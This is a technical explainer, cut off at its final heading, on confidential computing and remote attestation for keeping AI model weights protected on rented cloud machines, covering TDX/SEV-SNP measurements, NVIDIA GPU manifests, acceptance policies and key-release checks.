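# Verifying and monitoring confidential-computing attestation for AI models in the cloud

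## What attestation tells a model owner about a cloud machine

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that protection by examining signed evidence about the machine's hardware and software state before trusting it with a secret. Both are particularly useful to owners of AI models, because a trained model is expensive to make, is easy to copy, and often has to run on computers that belong to someone else.

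A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the part worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, without the owner's monitoring or usage limits.

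### Why encryption on disk is not enough

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but not while the model is running, because running a model means multiplying inputs by the weights' actual values. Techniques exist for computing on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference (running a trained model) requires. So the machine must hold the weights unencrypted at some point. On an ordinary rented server, the host operating system can read them there, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and any administrator with enough privilege.

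A trusted execution environment, or TEE, closes this gap in hardware. It is an isolated region whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read by normal means. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the processor encrypts the region's memory with keys that it generates internally and never exposes to software, so a host that dumps the memory gets ciphertext. The processor destroys the keys when the environment shuts down.

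A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE, for example on processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. It is convenient because applications run in it much as they would anywhere else. However, the protected region then contains a whole guest operating system, and a bug in any of its services could let an attacker in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a leaner TEE would avoid some of this exposure.

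### From a hash to a chip maker's signature

Isolation alone does little for an owner who cannot inspect the machine in person. An operator could leave isolation switched off, or start a tampered system inside a genuine confidential VM. The owner needs to know what hardware the machine is running on and what software it started with.

The second part of that knowledge comes from measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the original changes. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation, gives a simple example of how a machine collects measurements. Read-only firmware hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system kernel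 before starting that. Each stage keeps its record where the next stage cannot alter it, so a tampered kernel cannot erase the record of its tampering. Cohere's confidential VMs extend this chain to the inference workload.

These hashes only identify the software as it was at start-up. They don't show whether it is well written.

Evidence is a signed statement that the hardware produces about itself and the software started on it. Whoever checks the evidence can rely on the signature only if it traces back to someone they already trust, which in practice is the chip maker. In the arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the device holds a private key that exists nowhere outside its hardware, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The person checking uses the manufacturer's public key to check the certificate, then uses the certified key to check the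 evidence. There may be intermediate certificates, which are checked in the same way. A model owner can therefore assess a machine that nobody at the company has seen.

This design has two limits. An attacker who obtains a signing key, from the factory or from a chip, can forge evidence that is indistinguishable from genuine evidence. The certificate also shows only that a chip is genuine, not who has it or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues caution against treating every device from one manufacturer alike when deciding who gets access. They point out that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so an owner may reasonably trust a processor in a guarded data center and distrust the same model in a stranger's workshop.

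### Who checks, and who decides

RFC 9334 divides attestation into roles. The attester produces evidence. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and against reference values, which are the measurements and version numbers expected from approved software and firmware. It then issues a verdict, which the relying party uses to decide on an action, such as whether to hand over a key.

Suppose a company owns a speech-recognition model and rents a server to run it. The confidential VM on that server is the attester. The company's verifier holds two reference values, a kernel hash beginning 7c1e and a minimum firmware version of 12. The verifier sends the VM a nonce, a fresh random number, and the VM returns signed evidence containing the nonce, a kernel hash beginning 7c1e and firmware version 14. The verifier traces the signature to the chip maker, uses the nonce to confirm that the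 evidence is not a replay, and finds that both values pass. It then signs an attestation token, which contains its verdict and a time limit. The relying party, the service that holds the model's decryption key, reads the token and releases the key.

If the operator had added a logging module to the kernel, the evidence would still be genuine and its signature valid. But the hash would not begin with 7c1e, so the company would withhold its key.

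The relying party can apply stricter rules than the verifier does. For example, it might accept a token for a small speech model but reject the same token for the company's flagship model. Birkholz and colleagues also specify that the relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until an authentic verdict satisfies its policy. One organization can hold several of the roles. The chip maker is the "endorser", which vouches for the device with certificates.

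### Why a model needs two protected parts

The example leaves out the GPU or similar accelerator, which does most of a large model's computation. The accelerator is physically separate from the processor and has its own memory, through which weights, prompts and intermediate results pass. A confidential VM with an unprotected GPU would decrypt the weights securely and then send them unencrypted over a connection that the host controls.

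Current designs use a TEE in both the processor and the GPU. The confidential VM receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them, and re-encrypts them to send to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. For this link, Cohere uses a session based on SPDM, a protocol that lets hardware components authenticate one another and agree on keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative for accelerators that lack confidential-computing features, in which the processor's TEE takes exclusive control of the device. They warn that this approach is "not airtight" because the data crosses the link unencrypted.

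A machine with two TEEs produces two sets of evidence. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device and gives the example of a large router whose main slot collects evidence from the other slots and sends it all to the verifier. A confidential VM can do the same for its GPUs. The verifier has to appraise every part, because a faultless report on the processor doesn't show whether a GPU's debugging features were left on.

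*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, notes that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection also undermines the GPU's. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the processor from the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the protection. For now, an owner who rents Blackwell machines depends on two hardware vendors.

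### The parties and what each may not see

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architectures set out who does what in such a deployment. One covers confidential VMs, and the other covers containers managed by Kubernetes, which is scheduling software. Each has a page titled *Trust & Threat Model*, and the two assign responsibilities in nearly the same way. The table follows the version for confidential VMs. NVIDIA calls the model owner the "model provider".

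| Party | Controls | Others rely on it for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, contents of the guest image, key-release policy | Defining the approved workload | The customer's infrastructure, data stores and operational logs |
| Data owner | Approved users, data handling, retention | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights, model keys, model internals |
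| Platform operator | Host machines, firmware rollout, VM launch, network, storage | Availability and correct launch | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy | Correct enforcement and audit | Administration of hosts or VMs, by default |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Guest start-up code, attestation client, measurement tools | A correct implementation, and patches for it | Production model keys, unless it runs a trusted key-release service |

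The platform operator decides when firmware changes and how each VM starts, so its routine work largely determines whether attestation succeeds, but it may not see anything that attestation protects. Much of the difficulty in running these systems comes from this combination.

The key-release authority deserves the closest scrutiny in any assessment of a deployment. It runs the key broker, which releases a model's decryption key only to a machine with an acceptable verdict, and it manages the reference values. A team that both held this role and administered the hosts could approve an image it had tampered with and then give that image the key. NVIDIA separates the two duties only "by default", so it is worth checking whether a given operator has kept them separate.

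### What lies outside the protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who fully controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Their design aims to keep the weights confidential from that attacker, but not to keep the service running. NVIDIA states that confidential computing does not defend against denial of service, because the operator can power off the machine, block the network or refuse to launch the VM. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats confidentiality, integrity and availability as separate properties of trusted computers, and says TEEs provide the first two.

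More seriously, attestation does not show that approved code is safe. If the approved inference server has a bug in how it parses requests, its hash still matches the reference value, and an attacker who exploits the bug gets inside the TEE, where the weights are decrypted. A malicious image from the model owner would likewise pass attestation while copying out all of the data owner's prompts. Code review can partly address both problems, as can reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source and confirm that it yields the same binary.

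Attestation also doesn't cover side channels or physical attacks. A side channel leaks information indirectly, for instance through the timing of operations or the use of a shared cache. Physical attacks involve handling the hardware and can even undermine the attestation evidence. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both as residual risks of the company's own service, and adds that an observer can still see traffic patterns, such as the size and timing of requests. Some low-level firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed source. Attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and at a known version, but the model owner still has to trust its contents.

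Finally, the protection covers only one running copy of the weights. RAND notes that a second, less secure copy defeats otherwise comprehensive security, and an unencrypted backup on a training cluster is such a copy.

### Why owners want it all the same

The commercial case for confidential computing is that it lets a model's owner ship the model, encrypted, to a cloud or customer building that the owner does not control. NVIDIA compares this with two other ways of supplying a model. With a cloud API, the owner keeps the weights, but customers have to send their data out. Customers who run open weights on their own machines can keep their data in-house, but the owner has to give the model away. Confidential computing is meant to protect both the weights and the data.

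The security case rests on RAND's report, which defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored hackers and intelligence agencies. A system at SL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND first lists confidential computing as a measure at SL4, with the qualifier "when available". In mid-2024 RAND called it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production, though deployments in 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

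Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize what RAND requires of the technology at these two levels. The TEE must protect against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stay there. The code that runs in the TEE must be fixed in advance, audited to establish that it does not leak the weights, and signed.

Passing attestation alone leaves a machine today some way short of those conditions for SL4. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so the first condition depends on guards, locked halls and tamper protection. The key broker usually runs outside the TEE, which appears to fall short of the second condition, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND as effectively requiring key management inside the TEE. RAND also asks for four independent security layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. Confidential computing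 can supply part of that defense, but using it does not prove that a machine meets a given security level.

The prominent deployments of 2026 mostly protect users' data. In June, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, would extend to Google Cloud, on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards beyond confidential computing. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in the fleet, and for components that could leak user data, it roots software attestation in at least two independent vendors, so that one vendor's failure should not be enough to deceive a user's device. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a smaller deployment that explicitly protects weights, in which the voice-AI company Deepgram and the security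 firm Fortanix keep both model weights and audio encrypted during inference.

Cohere launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, its dedicated model-hosting service, on 16 September 2026. It combines confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs and uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier. A Cohere director told Kerner (2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*) that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens only when the environment boots or again on each request. This matters because a verification result does not stay valid indefinitely.

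### When an attestation is valid

It is tempting to think of "attested" as a property of a machine, like its serial number. It is better understood as a relation between four things: the evidence, the reference values, the collateral and the time. Collateral is the vendor-signed material that a verifier needs to judge evidence, namely certificates, revocation lists and data on patch levels. An attestation is valid at time *t* if all of the following hold:

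- the signature on the evidence leads back to the chip maker through certificates that the collateral in force at *t* still supports, with none revoked;
- the measurements and version numbers in the evidence satisfy the reference values in force at *t*, and the patch level satisfies the policy applied to the current collateral;
- the age of the evidence, *t* minus the time of its creation, is below the limit that the policy sets.

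For an AI model, these conditions have to hold for the processor and for every GPU. Birkholz and colleagues allow reference values to be ranges or sets as well as exact values, so "version 12 or higher" can be a reference value. They also extend freshness to both sides of the comparison. The evidence should reflect the machine's latest state, and the verdict should reflect the latest policy, certificates and reference values. The verdict can always be out of date, because either side can change just after the check.

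A machine can sign today the hashes that it recorded at start-up a month ago, so a recent signature does not mean that the hashes are recent. If an attacker has taken over a running program since start-up, the hashes will be unchanged.

The reverse case, in which an unchanged machine fails attestation, causes more daily trouble. The rented speech-recognition server, for example, runs firmware version 14 under a policy that accepts evidence for one hour. Its attestation is valid at nine on Monday and lapses just after ten, and new evidence restores it. On Wednesday the chip maker discloses a flaw and publishes collateral that marks version 15 as the first safe release, so the model owner raises the required minimum to version 15. The server hasn't changed, and its fresh evidence contains the same hashes and version number as on Monday, but the verifier now rejects it and will keep rejecting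 it until someone installs the new firmware.

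## Deciding which hardware and software states to accept

The speech-recognition company changed its acceptance policy, the set of rules a verifier applies to evidence, when it raised its minimum firmware version to 15. An owner has to write this policy before any machine requests the key, because a verifier can only compare a hash with values that someone has already approved.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the evidence to cover at least the processor, GPU, guest operating system, workload image, runtime policy and firmware. The system must also fail closed, meaning it withholds the key when evidence, reference values, policy or collateral do not match. If the policy leaves a field out, the platform operator can set that field to anything.

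### Launch measurements and boot registers

Evidence from Intel TDX contains a launch measurement (MRTD) and four runtime measurement registers (RTMR0 to RTMR3). Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what each holds on Google's machines. MRTD is a hash of the virtual firmware that the host loads when it builds the confidential VM. RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, including its Secure Boot settings. RTMR1 covers the boot loader, and RTMR2 covers the kernel and its command line. RTMR3 is available for the user's own entries.

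Software cannot write a chosen value into a runtime register. It can only extend the register, which means that the processor appends a new value to the current one, hashes the result and stores the hash:

`new RTMR = SHA-384(old RTMR || new value)`

The register starts at zero, so its final value depends on every entry and their order. The policy writer therefore has to predict the whole sequence. For example, if a company's kernel hash begins with 7c1e, RTMR2 will contain a digest that combines that hash with the hash of the command line, rather than the kernel hash itself.

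Boot chains also differ in which register they use for each component. enclaive's *Attestation Report* places the kernel in RTMR1, where Google's machines record the boot loader. An owner who moves between clouds therefore has to work out the expected values again. The evidence identifies both the guest and Intel's TDX module, the code that manages confidential VMs on the processor. Microsoft's *Azure Attestation EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* includes fields for the module's measurement and signer.

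AMD SEV-SNP produces a single launch measurement, which covers the initial firmware and the starting state of the virtual processors. According to Google Cloud, each virtual processor's state is hashed into the measurement in sequence. The same guest image therefore has different measurements on machines with 8 and 16 virtual processors, and the policy needs a separate value for each approved machine size.

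SEV-SNP has no runtime registers like Intel's. To cover the kernel, an owner can have the launch process put hashes of the kernel and its command line in the measured firmware. The alternative is a virtual TPM, an emulated security chip that records the boot sequence. However, Google Cloud notes that software attests the virtual TPM's measurements on its machines, whereas AMD's hardware attests the launch measurement.

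SEV-SNP evidence also includes the guest policy, a set of settings that the host supplies at launch and the processor enforces. These determine, for example, whether the host may debug the VM and whether a migration agent may move it. The model owner chooses which values to accept, since they can't be derived from a software build.

The policy needs a separate rule for the debug flag on either processor. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) defines a true-or-false field for TDX debug mode, in which the host can read the VM's processor state and private memory. A VM in that mode can show correct measurements while the host's operator copies the model weights. The draft names the field `tdx_td_attributes_debug`, but tokens from Intel's own verifier use `tdx_is_debuggable`. A rule copied from one verifier to the other would therefore refer to a field that isn't there, so the policy should treat a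 missing field as a failure.

### GPU mode, firmware and NVIDIA's manifests

An NVIDIA GPU protects its memory only in confidential-computing mode, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires that mode for every GPU on a node. Kubernetes labels show which nodes have the mode on, but the platform operator controls the labels, so they can't serve as evidence. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which defines the fields in the GPU verifier's tokens, has no separate field for the mode in version 3.0. A careful owner will therefore have the measured guest query the mode and stop if it is off. NVIDIA's template also includes a test in which a GPU that is not in the mode must fail to obtain a key.

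For the GPU's firmware, owners depend on Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), signed lists of the measurements that a particular release should produce. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defines the general format in its *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*. NVIDIA generates one manifest with each driver build and another with each build of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service, the two together cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, states recorded at start-up and during operation, and microcode that the driver loads. An IETF wiki page gives examples of the identifiers, such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, and shows that the service also has manifests for NVIDIA's switches and network cards.

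The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's information and fetches the manifests for those versions. It checks NVIDIA's signatures and compares the listed measurements with the ones the GPU has signed. If the measurements match, it sets the `measres` field to "success".

The verifier fetches the manifest for the reported version, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw can still match its own manifest. A successful result therefore shows that the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release, but the owner may not want to accept that release. The policy needs its own list of approved driver and VBIOS versions.

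The name "driver manifest" is also misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the manifest check still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module. The reply explained that the manifest covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The kernel driver helps set up the encrypted link to the GPU, so a malicious driver could expose data sent over that link. The processor's evidence therefore has to cover the driver. One method is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a root hash. If the kernel command line contains the root hash, RTMR2 covers the whole disk, including the driver.

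Genuine GPUs also sometimes fail the check against the manifests. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which one GPU measurement, at index 9, doesn't match. NVIDIA has reported failures on some older drivers after it disabled faulty memory channels in GPUs to keep them in service. The manifests' entries have generic numbered names, so an owner usually can't tell from a mismatch alone whether a harmless repair or tampering caused it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* describes a more ordinary failure, in which the verifier finds no manifest because confidential computing does not support the installed version. It is better to discover this while writing the policy than during a deployment.

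### The container image and the runtime policy

The container image holds the inference server. The policy should identify the image by digest, a hash of its contents, because whoever controls the image registry can move a tag such as "latest" to a different image. In NVIDIA's template, the publisher signs the image and the guest downloads it, which prevents the host from substituting another.

The runtime policy limits what the host may ask the guest to do after launch, including which images to run, which commands to execute and whether to allow debugging. The host delivers this policy, so the hardware has to record which one the guest received. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for containers in confidential VMs. A hash of the start-up data that contains the policy goes into the MRCONFIGID field on TDX or the HOSTDATA field on SEV-SNP, and the verifier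 compares it with the expected hash.

Both fields are separate from the launch measurement. If the acceptance policy omits them, an operator can start the approved firmware and kernel with a runtime policy that permits a root shell, and every other value will still match. Including them also lets the same hash cover the container digest, because the runtime policy lists the permitted images.

A single hash is hard to maintain because changing the image or command produces a new one. TrustMee, an experimental verifier, separates the fixed rules from the details of each deployment. It compares the rules with approved templates and reports the permitted images and commands in readable form. Trustee, the open-source verifier that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues extended, passes only the hash to its policy engine.

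Each field now has a natural source and a natural signer:

| Field | Source of the expected value | Who should sign it |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module, AMD processor firmware | The chip maker's releases | Intel or AMD |
| Launch measurement | A rebuild of the virtual firmware, or the cloud provider's published value | The firmware's builder, then the model owner |
| TDX runtime registers | A calculation from the guest image and its boot sequence | The image's builder, then the model owner |
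| SEV-SNP guest policy, debug flags, GPU mode | The owner's choice | The model owner |
| GPU driver firmware and VBIOS | NVIDIA's manifests, limited to approved versions | NVIDIA for the manifests, the model owner for the list of versions |
| Container image digest | A build of the inference server | The image's builder, then the model owner |
| Runtime policy | A file generated for the deployment | The model owner, and the data owner if it relies on the limits |

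NVIDIA's template makes the software provider and the platform operator responsible for the guest image's reference value. They can reasonably supply it, but a model owner who doesn't trust the operator with the weights shouldn't let the operator approve it alone.

### Rebuilding, trusting or recording a measurement

A reproducible build is the best way to link a measurement to readable source code. Every step has to be reproducible, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the steps as compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the protected image. More than one party also has to run the build. If only the model owner runs it, the data owner cannot rule out a hidden function that reveals prompts, and if only the service provider runs it, the model owner cannot rule out one that reveals weights.

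Reproducible builds take work because a timestamp or a changed library version can alter the hash. Matching binaries can also all be compromised if every builder downloads the same tampered compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about SGX, an earlier Intel TEE, whose build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Where a full rebuild is impractical, they suggest analyzing the binary to compare it with the source, or using a third party's binary that others have already checked.

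Even after a perfect rebuild, someone still has to calculate the launch measurement from the resulting binary. The calculation also depends on the virtual machine's settings. NVIDIA's edition of the template for confidential VMs on AMD processors calls for confirmation of the exact build of QEMU (the program that launches the VM) and a hash of the firmware variant.

Owners cannot rebuild closed firmware, so for much of the chip and GPU they have to trust a publisher's signed value. How much they delegate depends on their acceptance rule. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues compare pinning a hash with authorizing a signer for the code that a verifier runs, and owners face the same choice for firmware. Pinning a hash prevents a return to an older version, but the owner has to edit the policy for each release. Authorizing a signer avoids those edits but also admits old releases with known flaws until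 their signatures expire or the publisher revokes them. Publishers may also offer their own ratings. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the labels "experimental", "usable", "stable" and "latest" for Confidential Space, its environment for protected containers. A policy that accepts every "stable" image leaves the decision to Google. Anyone who steals a publisher's signing key can also approve whatever they like.

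The quickest method is for the owner to start a machine that appears to be clean and copy its measurements into the policy. If someone has already tampered with that machine, the policy will accept the tampered state. Some recorded values can also be specific to that machine. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* lists only the values that stay the same across hardware and configurations. An operator who records every value may find that the next machine fails attestation, and may then loosen the policy to get it running.

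For a valuable model, it makes sense to rebuild the guest and the inference server, accept signed values for closed firmware but pin the firmware versions, and use values recorded from a machine only to check the calculated ones. If the two differ, the discrepancy needs an explanation before either enters the policy.

### A signed list for named weights

These decisions have to reach the key broker in a form that the parties can inspect. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open, pre-1.0 format for this purpose. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a manifest identifies particular weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving image and the platform evidence that the broker must require. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key-release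 service, both sign it. The format also includes rules for renewing permission while the model runs.

The joint signature prevents either party from producing a valid new list alone. But an attacker could write a manifest and sign it with two keys of their own, so the broker has to pin the identity of the approved manifest beforehand, as it does in the public example.

That example creates a manifest, signs it with both keys, verifies the signatures and pins the manifest at the broker. The broker releases the key when it receives the approved measurement. If it receives a different one, representing a modified serving stack, it refuses and gives the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, obtained these results for the Agentic AI Foundation article using version 0.28.2 of the software kit.

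*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the broker and the workload run in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence, a placeholder key and no confidential hardware. The public test suite doesn't use confidential hardware either. The software passes all 91 of its cases, which are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, but the cases use synthetic certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The results show that the reference code follows its own rules, but anyone adopting the format still has to test it on the machines they intend to use.

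According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The company also says that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This supports the claim that the kit is reproducible, but each customer's serving image needs the same test.

### A sample policy

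Suppose the speech-recognition company rents a confidential VM with Intel TDX and one H100 GPU. It might write the policy below. The version names and hashes are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

```
POLICY speech-model, revision 8
SIGNED BY model owner and key custodian
APPLIES TO weights with hash e90b

Refuse by default.
Treat a missing or unreadable field as a mismatch.

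Release the key only if ALL of these hold:

  PROCESSOR
    evidence signature   is valid
    patch level          meets the patching rule
    TDX module           is an approved Intel release
    debug                = false
    MRTD                 in {a41f}         virtual firmware
    RTMR0                in {03be, 5d72}   two machine sizes
    RTMR1                in {c8e0}         boot loader
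    RTMR2                in {d4a9}         kernel, command line
    RTMR3                = all zeros       unused
    MRCONFIGID           in {2f96}         runtime policy

  GPU
    number of reports    = 1
    report signature     is valid
    manifest signatures  are valid
    measres              = success
    secboot              = true
    dbgstat              = disabled
    hardware model       = H100
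    driver version       in {D31, D32}
    VBIOS version        in {V12}

Before approving these hashes, reviewers confirm that:
    the command line contains the disk's dm-verity root hash
    the guest stops if confidential GPU mode is off
    the runtime policy permits only container image b6d3
    the runtime policy denies shell access and new commands
```

An approved server matches every line and receives the key. If the operator adds an option to the kernel's command line, RTMR2 changes and the broker refuses to release the key. If the operator leaves the guest unchanged but supplies a runtime policy that allows a shell, only MRCONFIGID changes, but that mismatch is enough for the broker to refuse. If the operator installs an older VBIOS, the processor's measurements stay the same, and `measres` may still be "success" because NVIDIA has a manifest for the old version. The broker still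 refuses, because the old version is not on its list of accepted VBIOS versions.

The rule on the number of reports is needed because a policy that only checks every report received would pass a machine that sent no GPU report. Intel describes its verifier and NVIDIA's as independent services, so the broker has to require a result from each.

The rules also list the accepted values and reject all others. Depending on the version of NVIDIA's claims, a failed comparison appears in `measres` as "fail" or "comparison-fail", so a rule that rejected only "fail" would accept "comparison-fail". In version 2.0, the claim about a manifest's signature is true only if the certificates and the driver or VBIOS version also pass. In version 3.0, it covers only the signature, and separate claims report the other checks. The company should record which version its policy expects and review the rules before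 changing versions.

### Why an approved measurement can still be unsafe

Attestation cannot tell safe code from unsafe code, so the people who approve the measurement have to judge whether the code is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that if they approve a serving application that can export its weights, the application will pass attestation.

Reviewers need to trace every route by which weights or keys could leave the protected environment, including logs, crash reports and administrative commands. They also need to check unmeasured inputs. For example, if the inference server reads its logging level from a file that the host supplies, the operator can change what the server logs without changing the server's hash. Such settings should be in the measured image or the runtime policy, or the server should ignore them.

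Smaller images make this review easier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also note that a well-designed loader can serve many models without frequent changes, so one thorough review can stay useful for some time. Outside reviewers can help if they have the source. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack of Model Vault so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. The auditors would also need to reproduce a running service's measurement from the published code for their audit to apply to that service.

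### Control over policy edits

Anyone who can edit the policy can approve a tampered image and have the broker release the key to it, so edit access is as sensitive as the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an even shorter route through a cloud provider's key-management service. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at the provider can find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that protects them and edit the key's policy to give themselves decryption access. None of these steps involves a TEE. Running a custom key service on the owner's machine removes this route, but the owner must then protect the keys, secure the connection and validate the evidence correctly, each of which is difficult. The owner's administrators also remain a risk if one of them can change the list of accepted states alone.

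Anyone who can edit a source from which the broker takes its rules can in effect edit the rules. The key service described in Calimero Network's *Verification & Measurement* fetches its measurement policy from a release page on GitHub, and pinning the file by hash is optional. Without the pin, anyone who can replace that file can decide which machines receive keys. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues warn that a verifier with several policies must not choose among them based on the claims it is examining, since a malicious component could claim to be whatever platform has the most favorable rules.

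An owner can reduce these risks by requiring two people from separate teams to sign each revision, keeping every revision in version control and pinning the current one at the broker. The reference values, the list of trusted signers and the pin need the same protection. The broker should also reject revisions older than the current one. Otherwise an attacker could restore revision 7, with both signatures intact, and obtain the key for an image the company removed in revision 8 because of a security flaw.

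## Checking a machine before releasing the model key

Once the speech-recognition company has signed and pinned revision 8 of its policy, it can start its rented server, an Intel TDX machine with one H100 GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides such a deployment into twelve steps. The first six cover building the image, encrypting the weights, registering the reference values and launching the confidential VM. In the last six, the server requests the key, produces evidence, passes the checks, receives the key, decrypts the weights and starts accepting customers' requests.

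### The nonce and the one-time key

The guest first fetches the encrypted weights, which can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the weights as unreadable without the key, but warn that a thief could keep a copy until someone steals the key or breaks the cipher. They describe envelope encryption, a common arrangement in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the first. The encrypted ("wrapped") key can be stored or sent with the weights, and the guest sends it to the key service to be unwrapped.

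In slides from 2024, Ortiz divides this exchange into three requests to Trustee, which includes a key broker as well as a verifier. The guest calls `/auth` and receives a nonce. It sends its evidence and a public key to `/attest` and receives an attestation token. It then presents the token at `/resource` and receives the secret, encrypted so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

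The guest generates a new key pair for each load and keeps the private key in protected memory. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and writes the hash into "report data", a 64-byte field in the TDX evidence. The guest can put anything in this field, and the signature on the evidence covers it.

The signed evidence includes a hash of the guest's public key because the nonce alone would not stop the host from stealing the model key. All of the guest's network traffic passes through the host, which could forward genuine evidence to the broker but replace the guest's public key with its own. Without the hash, the broker would then encrypt the model key for the host. Because the substituted key doesn't match the hash, the broker refuses to release the model key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the same point about protected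 services in general, that evidence describes an environment and something else has to tie that environment to the endpoint that receives the data.

### Evidence from the processor and the GPU

The cybersecurity company CENSUS traced how the processor is attested on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the guest first obtains a local report that nobody outside the machine can verify. A quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed program that runs in its own TEE outside the confidential VM, then turns the report into a signed quote. The cloud provider deploys this enclave, so the provider may be at fault when a guest can't produce a quote.

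The GPU signs its own report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, explains that the GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. Different firmware therefore produces a different key. The report contains 64 measurement records, data identifying the driver and VBIOS versions, and the nonce that the guest supplied.

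### Certificates, revocation and measurements

The verifier next traces both signatures to the chip manufacturers. It uses Intel's collateral for the processor and checks a chain of five certificates for the GPU. Two of these certificates come from the GPU and three, including the root, come from NVIDIA's driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy. It also checks NVIDIA's online status service for revoked certificates in the chain.

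NVIDIA can revoke a certificate with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which also fills a warning field in the token. A broker should treat a certificate on hold as a failure unless the owner has explicitly decided otherwise in advance.

The verifier then compares the measurements with the reference values and signs a token. A token can have a valid signature even if the machine fails the owner's policy. Intel (2026) publishes a sample token, valid for 300 seconds, for a TDX machine with GPUs. The token lists the machine's patch status as "OutOfDate" and includes six security advisories, yet Intel's service issued it. A broker that checked only the signature and expiry time would release the key to an unpatched machine.

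According to Intel, the token includes a list of unmatched policies only if at least one policy failed to match. Its absence could mean that every policy matched or that the service evaluated none. The broker should therefore check that its own policy is in the list of matched policies.

It should also compare the token with the original quote. CENSUS argues that a client that skips this comparison moves its root of trust from the hardware to the verifier's web service. In its tests, CENSUS found a non-malicious bug in Intel's service that illustrated the risk, and reported it to Intel.

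### From the sealed key to the first request

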